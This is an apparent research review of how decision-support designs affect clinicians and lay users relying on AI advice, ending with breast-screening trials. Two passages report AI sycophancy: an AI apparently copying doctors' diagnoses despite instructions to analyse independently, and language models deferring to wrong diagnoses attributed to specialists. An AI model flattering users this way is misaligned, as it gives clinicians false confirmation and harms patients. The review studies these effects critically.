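The groups differed in the information the AI received as well as in the order of the two opinions. When the doctor answered first, the AI received the doctor's answers together with the case. Its instructions, quoted in the 2025 preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, were to complete an independent analysis before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not done so.

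Everett and colleagues checked whether seeing a doctor's diagnoses first influenced the AI's supposedly independent list of five. They took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each order, matched so that both halves covered the same patients, and counted how often the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48 percent of the AI-second cases and 3 percent of the AI-first cases. In the AI-first cases, the AI wrote its list without seeing any doctor's answer, so the 3 percent shows how much complete overlap to expect from medical knowledge alone. For next steps, the figures were 52 percent for AI-second and 24 percent for AI-first.

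Everett and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and the sample is small, but the percentages for diagnoses correspond to 14 cases against one, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. They connect the gap with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A common training method rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

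A doctor who finds all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list may take this as confirmation from an independent source. If the AI's output partly copies the doctor's answer, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. In the example with 1,000 scans, such an AI would repeat the doctor's error on some of the 150 scans that only the AI would otherwise read correctly. This copying may also have contributed to the lower scores on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI came second, although the trial did not test this.

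Instructing the model was evidently not enough to prevent the problem. It would be more reliable to run the AI on the case alone, store its answer and reveal it after the doctor has responded. The AI in the veterinary study worked from the image, so it could not copy the radiologist. Designers of systems built on language models need to create that separation deliberately, because a chat window passes everything the user has typed to the model.

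### Advice on request, delays and other forcing designs

Having people answer before seeing the AI's advice is one of several cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and other measures that interrupt a quick judgement so that the person thinks the case through. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations.

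The analysis covered 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the two ordinary designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and one of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs showed the same explanation only after the participant clicked for it, waited 30 seconds or gave an answer, depending on the design.

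| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those with ordinary explanations, but still much less often than people without any AI. Over all meals, forcing did not significantly improve accuracy, which suggests that it also led participants to reject some right advice. Calculated from the rounded averages, accuracy on meals where the AI was right was about 72 percent with ordinary explanations and 67 percent with forcing.

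When the AI is right 75 percent of the time, those two effects roughly cancel out. If it were right 90 percent of the time, the same differences would raise overall accuracy by about two points through the cases it got wrong, but lower it by four or five points through the cases it got right. The case for forcing is therefore weaker when the AI is more accurate, unless the errors forcing prevents are especially harmful.

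The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over delaying the AI's advice or showing it on request. Fogliato and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from two earlier studies of lay participants. Green and Chen found a marginal gain in 2019 when people made a prediction before seeing the AI's, but a 2021 study led by Fogliato found no difference.

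Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task harder. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with the forcing designs, but not reliably so. The more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies these designs to writing with AI, summarises the result as better decisions but lower usability. This overstates the benefit of forcing, because decisions improved only when the AI was wrong.

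Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2 to 11 percent in the high group. The rise from 3 to 6 percent in the low group was not significant. On choosing the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent. The evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking therefore depends on the score used.

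Forcing has since failed in at least one professional setting, psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In its review of earlier work, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs, tested with 373 participants, did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern in fully correct answers about meals.

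The same review covers an experiment on partial explanations, in which people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. In five other studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This may explain why partial explanations helped less than complete ones, since they leave more of the checking to the user. A hospital that wants radiologists to check the software should therefore make checking easy, for example by showing where on the scan it found a lesion, rather than withhold information to make them think.

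### How much detail people want, and when

With staging by depth, the system may show the AI's answer immediately and its reasons in steps. Designers often call this progressive disclosure and hope it will give users the information they need without overloading them.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied staged disclosure with the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It used a simple statistical model that gave each word a weight. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. Another also coloured each word, as the user typed, to show how it affected the gauge.

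In their main experiment, 74 online workers saw animations of both versions and then wrote about an emotional experience with each. Before using them, the workers expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, exactly half preferred each version. Trust and reported workload did not differ reliably between the two. However, 13 people who preferred the plain gauge complained that the colours were distracting.

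Some people preferred less detail for troubling reasons. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge believed it took the whole context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which considered only individual words. The colours also revealed apparent mistakes, such as marking "isolated" as unimportant, that users could not see with the gauge alone.

In a follow-up study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students about when they wanted the extra detail. Half saw coloured words while they typed. The others could reveal them after finishing, by clicking a button to see how the program had calculated the rating. Several students wanted to see only the few most important words. Some were confused when most of their words were green but the gauge was low, because they had assumed that every word counted equally. One student eventually worked out that a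 few strong words could outweigh many mild ones.

Springer and Whittaker conclude that designers should start with simplified feedback and let users explore further when they want to. This is reasonable advice for avoiding distraction and confusion. However, their suggestion that users may benefit when the simpler display hides potential errors does not transfer well to decision support. A radiologist has to notice the software's errors to override them, and a display that hides them may lead the radiologist to trust the software more than is warranted. The studies measured what users thought of the system rather than whether they made better decisions with it.

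In an experiment reported in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 participants either brief or detailed descriptions of an AI system's training data, shown all at once or in steps. According to the published abstract, participants preferred the detailed descriptions, although they found them more demanding. They also rated the AI higher on trust and fairness and felt that they understood it better. Showing the information in steps did not effectively reduce mental load, but participants felt that they learned more.

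Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, appears to describe the same experiment, since the author, conference, number of participants and four versions match. But the page reports different results, saying that detail shown in steps was no more demanding than a summary and that users preferred the summaries. The published abstract is the safer source, and it does not support the common belief that layering makes detailed explanations easier to absorb.

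According to the project page, each participant also saw only one version, so each version had about eight participants. With groups that small, one or two unusual participants can change the result. The page's claim that showing detail in steps is now a proven design is much too strong.

### How little time people spend on explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare different formats of explanation and found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations, whatever the format. Their analysis covers 283 online participants who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most conditions), and then gave a final answer.

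Participants spent less than five seconds on this second step in 45 percent of cases. They took about half as long when the AI's answer matched their first answer as when it differed. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87 percent of participants missed it. The instruction appeared only when the AI's answer matched the participant's, so participants had little reason to read further.

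Participants were right 66 percent of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72 percent afterwards. Those who decided within two seconds were no less accurate than those who took longer, perhaps because participants spent more time on harder cases. Their final accuracy was no better than that of the AI, which was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 percent.

Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was wrong, but still only 48 percent of the time if it was right. The longer someone had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it, even though slower answers were about as accurate as faster ones. This looks more like the entrenchment that answering first can cause than justified confidence, although the researchers did not randomly assign how long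 people thought.

People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the explanation was a text or a bar chart than when there was none. When participants without experience of AI read text explanations and disagreed with the AI, they followed its advice almost as often when it was wrong (73 percent) as when it was right (77 percent). The comparison between formats is less reliable because the researchers tested texts and bar charts in a later round than the other versions, with a different AI model, and looked for these patterns only after collecting the data.

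*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026, in *Decision Support Systems*) looks more closely at why a clear explanation might mislead. The researchers asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. About half saw an explanation of which features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half of the time.

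In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants who found the AI more transparent were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. In the statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for the increase in switching to wrong answers. With both beliefs held constant, participants who found the AI more transparent accepted wrong advice less often. The researchers therefore argue that transparency helps people examine advice but also gives them reasons to stop examining it.

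This does not establish that giving people explanations increased over-reliance. Participants rated the AI's transparency themselves, and a person who already likes AI may rate it as clear and competent and also follow it more. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, and seeing one had a correlation of only 0.105 with the number of switches to wrong answers, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. People who found the AI more transparent also switched more often from a wrong answer to a right one, by almost the same amount. Perceived transparency was therefore associated with more reliance in general, much as explanations were in the earlier experiment on beer reviews. Participants also received no feedback, and explanations have performed worst under that condition.

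### Choosing a design for a purpose

The table separates the effects that a hospital might care about. Blank cells mark outcomes for which these experiments provide no useful comparison.

| Design | Accuracy | Workload or time | Trust | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering before seeing the AI | Less wrong advice accepted, but less right advice too; no reliable overall gain | No reliable difference in time | | Less useful to veterinary radiologists; equally popular with doctors |
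| Forcing designs as a group | Better when the AI is wrong; no overall gain | More complex, but not harder | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| More detailed information | | Higher in Anik and Bunt; unchanged in Springer and Whittaker | Higher in Anik and Bunt; unchanged in Springer and Whittaker | Preferred in Anik and Bunt; evenly split in Springer and Whittaker |
| Detail in steps | | No effective reduction | | Stronger sense of learning |

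If a hospital mainly wants to limit the harm from AI errors, some evidence supports asking radiologists for a provisional judgement before showing them the AI's answer, especially when the AI is only moderately accurate or its errors are dangerous. Radiologists should then have an easy way to get a colleague's opinion when they disagree with the AI, since those who answered first were less likely to ask for one. If the AI is much more accurate than the radiologists and its errors are not especially harmful, the evidence favours showing its answer at once.

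The hospital can vary the order from scan to scan. Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing it based on the AI's confidence, and a rule learned from past cases could also choose the order. The breast screening trials described later include software that alerts radiologists only after they finish their reading.

Provisional judgements would also let the hospital measure how its radiologists respond to right and wrong advice. It could ask for them on a random sample of scans and show the AI's answer immediately on the rest. This would avoid adding a step to every reading, although radiologists may behave somewhat differently on the sampled scans.

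Showing detail on request is a reasonable way to help people understand a system. It keeps the screen clear for those who find the extra information distracting, and others can still read the system's reasons. None of these experiments shows that it helps people catch more errors. The AI's answer and any known weakness on the kind of scan being read should therefore be visible without a click, because radiologists who see no reason to doubt the software are unlikely to look for one.

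## Experiments on accepting, changing and rejecting advice

A hospital has to decide both what the software shows radiologists and what they may do with its answer. It might require them to accept or reject the answer unchanged, let them adjust it within limits, or let them replace it. These rules affect whether people use the advice and how well they use it.

### Adjustable advice and adoption

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) looked for a way to reduce this reluctance. In their first study, 288 participants estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They also learned that a statistical model using the same facts was off by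 17.5 percentiles on average.

In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants in three groups had to choose in advance between a model's forecasts and their own. In the group that had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model. In the group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent did, as did 73 percent in the group that could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The two groups that could make changes were also more accurate. The researchers attribute this to wider use of the model, since people in the group that could not make changes were no worse at forecasting.

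A second study, with 816 online participants, varied how far people could change the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them, 47 percent chose the model. The share was 71 percent when people could change forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Such small changes do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct errors.

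People tend to become averse to an algorithm after seeing it fail, so a third study gave participants feedback on a first round of forecasts before they chose a method for the second. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and more often chose to use an algorithm again. Limiting the size of their adjustments also led to better forecasts in the second round.

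One group in the first study saw the model's forecast before each answer and could use it as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who had to forecast without seeing it. They too were more accurate than the take-it-or-leave-it group. A hospital may therefore get much of the benefit just by showing the software's score on every screen.

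### When the power to intervene lowers accuracy

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task with 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants chose between forecasts from the model and forecasts from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to use the chosen forecast unchanged, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

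Letting participants change the model's forecasts raised the share of choices that went to the model from 66 to 73 percent, but it also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. More worryingly, participants did slightly less about the worst errors, which it was their job to catch, than about the rest. They changed 60 percent of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64 percent of the better ones. When they changed a forecast, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was small.

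Participants had little chance to do better because they saw the same facts as the model and received no feedback, and a large error probably meant that a student's score was unusual given those facts. A radiologist who has met the patient may have better grounds for changing the model's answer.

Both results can hold because permission to adjust affects accuracy in two ways. More people use the model, but some of them make its forecasts worse. Let u be the share who use it when its forecasts are fixed and v the share who use it when they can adjust them. Let g be the extra error people make without the model, and d the error that their adjustments add. Permission to adjust improves average accuracy when

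(v − u)g > vd.

With the shares from the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues (u = 0.32, v = 0.76) and the harm found by Sele and Chugunova (d = 0.6), letting people adjust the model would improve forecasts overall if their own forecasts were more than about 1.04 percentiles worse than the model's (g > 1.04). In the Zurich experiment, the alternative to the model was another person's equally accurate forecasts, so g was zero and wider use of the model could not make up for any harm from people's adjustments. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines two experiments and treats the people who switch to the model as average forecasters.

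Under the inequality, if a hospital's radiologists can ignore the software and would do much worse without it, giving them some freedom to adjust its answers is probably worth a few bad changes. If they have to use the software, that freedom can't increase adoption, so only the quality of their changes matters.

Experts may give a model's score little weight when they have information the model lacks. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, which the models did not use. Admission has no single right answer,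 so the experiment is weak evidence of how good the officers' judgement was. Studies of overrides by judges and social workers address that question more directly.

### Wrong advice and experience

Researchers often plant errors in advice to find out how people respond to them. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes this experiment among those in which wrong suggestions sharply reduced readers' accuracy. Because the AI was simulated, the experiment did not measure how often a real product makes errors.

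A newer study compares doctors at different stages of training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a plausible estimate and one with a wrong estimate. The wrong estimates were off by a median of 41 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

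| Right recommendation | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging and seem to have recognised the planted errors. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents' median confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

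The study had no condition without AI, so the drop from 77 to 45 percent may reflect both early-stage residents being misled by wrong estimates and their losing the help of right ones. The AI's errors were also large and frequent. Real software that makes fewer and smaller errors could more easily mislead experienced doctors who aren't expecting an error. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues doubt that training level is a sufficient safeguard, and they read earlier research as showing that experience reduces vulnerability to wrong advice without removing it.

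Training people to use AI may not stop them from following its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. However, the review finds that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of an AI's real errors rather than planted ones. In 2021 they tested 94 student and qualified radiographers with an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations. Its feedback improved participants' accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, for students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Participants trusted the AI less by the end, which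 was reasonable given how often it was wrong.

Outside medicine, wrong advice also influenced judgements about defendants in two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers varied whether participants received the advice before or after giving a provisional judgement.

### Scoring acceptances and rejections

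An experiment with planted errors tests whether people can resist bad advice, but a hospital also needs to know whether they reject good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports counts that can be used to estimate both. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees examined 100 images taken inside the ear, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI's diagnosis. The main question was whether each image showed chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither.

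In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Yi and colleagues counted the AI's recommendation as accepted if the clinician's later diagnosis matched it.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Recommendation accepted | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Final answer right after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 95.9% |
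| Final answer right after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 31.7% |

Senior and junior residents accepted the AI's recommendation about equally often, but when they rejected it, the seniors were right almost three times as often as the juniors. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would miss this difference.

The high accuracy after accepting comes mainly from the AI, which was right on 95 of the 100 images, so it is not evidence of the clinicians' good judgement. That figure and the published counts imply that the AI was right in roughly 445 of the 499 disagreements. Clinicians would therefore have been right in about 89 percent of the disagreements if they had accepted every recommendation without looking at the image. Their final answers were right in 412, or 83 percent.

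Even so, the clinicians could tell good advice from bad to a considerable degree. The AI was wrong in about a tenth of all the disagreements, but in more than a third of those where clinicians rejected its recommendation. In the terms of the example with 1,000 scans, they accepted about 85 percent of right advice (a) and about 30 percent of wrong advice (b). They would still have scored higher by accepting every recommendation, because their rejections corrected 33 of the AI's errors but also turned down between 60 and 70 right answers.

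With AI, the professors' accuracy across all the images rose from 79 to 90 percent, the senior residents' from 65 to 94 percent and the junior residents' from 54 to 87 percent. All three groups stayed below the AI's own accuracy of 95 percent. The senior residents, who had accepted more of the AI's recommendations than the professors, overtook them.

The right acceptance rate depends on how often the AI is correct when it and the radiologist disagree. If the AI had been wrong in half of the disagreements, accepting 79 percent of its recommendations would have been careless. To judge its radiologists' overrides, a hospital therefore has to find out the correct answer in at least a sample of disagreements, including those in which the radiologist accepted the AI's recommendation.

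The counts from the ear study reflect more than the response to advice. In 33 readings, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI's answer matched their first, so some changes must reflect ordinary variation between two readings three months apart. Every clinician did the reading with AI second, so practice may have contributed to their gains. The images may have been easier than usual because the researchers kept only those on which two specialists had agreed.

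### Who bears responsibility

People may weigh advice differently if someone else shares the blame for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians and ten written cases based on a Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, the physician gave a provisional diagnosis and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from the language model GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

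Three groups read a statement about responsibility at the start and further prompts during the cases, while a control group read nothing about responsibility. One version made the physician fully responsible, and another divided responsibility equally between the physician and the AI's developers. In the third, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

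| Group | Final diagnoses right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No statement | 59% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 72% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 21 points. Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, though not statistically significantly, and it clearly made physicians worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy. The dynamic group's gap of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy is probably a difference between averages. If so, it shows that these physicians knew roughly how often they were right, but not that they knew which of their answers were wrong.

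The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than the other two groups, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points.

Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility may have led physicians to take less care, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and nobody faced real liability. The dynamic version also changed both the message about responsibility and its timing, so a plain reminder to check the case again might have worked just as well. Testing that would require another group that saw a neutral prompt at each disagreement.

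The study had only 24 physicians in each group, so the result needs repeating before a hospital changes its liability rules. The prompt is easy to try, though physicians might start to ignore it if it appeared every day. Another way to intervene at the moment of disagreement is to require a written reason for an override, as some hospitals do for drug-safety alerts.

### Systems that give way when the user objects

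Unlike a fixed score on a screen, a language model can revise its answer in conversation with a radiologist. This helps if the radiologist supplies new information, such as an old operation that explains a shadow on the scan. But if the model changes its answer whenever the radiologist objects, its agreement is no evidence that the radiologist is right, because it would have agreed either way.

In the example with 1,000 scans, the radiologist working alone is right on 800. Before any discussion, the radiologist and the AI agree on 750 scans and are right on 700 of those, or 93 percent, so agreement is a good reason for extra confidence. If the radiologist objects at every disagreement and the model always switches to the radiologist's answer, they agree on all 1,000 scans but are right on only 800. The 150 scans on which only the AI was right become shared errors, and the hospital loses its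 reason for extra confidence, because agreed answers are no more accurate than the radiologist's own 80 percent. If the model switched in a random half of the disagreements, the two would agree on 875 scans and be right on 750 of those, or 86 percent.

Language models can be quite easily swayed by suggestions. For *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 diagnostic scenarios in March 2026. Half of the scenarios included images, and each scenario came in three versions. One was neutral, one added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributed that wrong diagnosis to a specialist.

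The models' accuracy ranged from 53.5 to 65.0 percent with neutral wording and from 28.5 to 44.0 percent when a specialist supposedly supported the wrong diagnosis. The odds of a sycophantic answer were almost three times as high when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to the specialist as when the hint was unattributed. In the specialist version, the models reported about the same confidence in their right and wrong answers, so a user could not have used their reported confidence to spot the errors.

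Some of this deference may be sensible, since a specialist's opinion is evidence and a model that is right only about 60 percent of the time can benefit from it. A test in which the specialist is always wrong cannot separate reasonable deference from flattery. But either kind of deference makes the answer less useful to a doctor who wants an independent check.

The wrong diagnosis was part of the question, so Geduk and colleagues did not test whether a model abandons an answer it has already given. They cite earlier studies in which misleading hints and false claims from supposed authorities made models drop answers they otherwise got right. They asked their questions in Turkish and left the models' extended reasoning modes off, so the same models might resist better in other settings.

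No doctors took part, so the test measured the models' accuracy, not the effect on anyone's decision. The trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses, did not test that effect either. To measure it, researchers could have doctors discuss the same cases with two versions of a model, one that changes its answer when a doctor objects and one that changes it only when given new evidence, and compare the doctors' final diagnoses and confidence.

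## Trials of AI in breast screening

Most participants in the experiments so far knew that their answers would not affect anyone. In breast screening, researchers have tested AI on real patients' scans and changed the number of radiologists who read each scan. Among tasks in which AI flags findings in images, Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

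### Screening without AI

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years or so. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each scan, which is called double reading. In Norway, if either sees something suspicious, two or three radiologists discuss the scan at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives the Norwegian figures for 2024. Out of every 1,000 women screened, about 72 had a scan that went to a consensus meeting, 32 were recalled and 6 had cancer. The other 26 recalls were false positives.

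Double reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer found.

Even two radiologists miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a screening that did not find it and the next scheduled screening. Some interval cancers grow quickly after the scan, but 20 to 30 percent already showed highly suspicious signs on the scan, according to studies cited by Lång and colleagues. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so their number is an important check on any change to a programme. Their number also affects sensitivity, the share of all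 cancers that screening finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists do not recall for further tests.

### Three ways to add AI

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) distinguishes three ways of adding AI to screening: sorting scans by risk score, replacing one of the two readers, and marking suspicious areas on the screen. With sorting, two radiologists usually read the higher-risk scans and one radiologist, or nobody, reads the rest.

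The largest randomised trial so far combined sorting with marks. It stopped short of deferral, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, the AI program Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of scans would fall at each level. The score determined how many radiologists read the scan and whether they could see the AI's marks. The counts below are from Lång and colleagues' report on the first 80,000 women, about half of whom were in the AI group.

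| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks | Scans | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start, in their list of scans and next to the image. The AI's marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the scan and switched them on, so MASAI used staged disclosure for the marks but not for the score. The software also flagged about 1 percent of scans as the riskiest, and radiologists were told to recall the women in this group unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

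*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI group | Standard double reading |
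| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives.

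The trial mainly tested whether screening with fewer readings would miss too many cancers. Lång and colleagues designed it as a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers after weighing these cancers against the saving in readings. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed the test because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20.

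However, the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. With standard reading, about 176 of every 100,000 women would have an interval cancer, and the results are compatible with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the finding by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the drop as non-significant.

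The extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78 percent even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years (82 compared with 93, based on the published rates). Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so, apart from chance, the remaining 65 would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Some may be dangerous cancers found a few years sooner, which is the purpose of screening. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which a woman is exposed to unnecessary treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her.

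The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. The lowest grade of the most common in situ cancer, the grade most likely to be harmless, was equally rare in both groups. The next round of screening should make this clearer, because earlier detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find.

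### What MASAI cannot separate

Screening in the AI group combined several changes, including fewer readings, visible risk scores, marks, sorted lists of scans and an instruction to recall the riskiest cases. Screening in the control group had none of these changes. The trial therefore measured their combined effect and cannot show how much came from sorting and how much from the marks.

Removing a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the extra detections probably came from something that radiologists saw. But the sorting also affected what they saw. Radiologists reading the high-risk list knew that cancer was much more common there, and about one scan in 14 on that list led to a cancer diagnosis. Lång and colleagues expected this knowledge to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less ready to recall women with low scores. To separate the effects, researchers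 would need further groups, such as one with sorting but no visible scores or marks and another in which two radiologists read every scan with marks. Without that evidence, a hospital that buys only one of the two functions cannot count on the same results.

Radiologists in the trial also overrode the software many times. Among the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 scans as extra high risk. Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased recalls in the AI group by more than a third. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall them depends on how many later developed cancer.

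### PRAIM and its delayed alert

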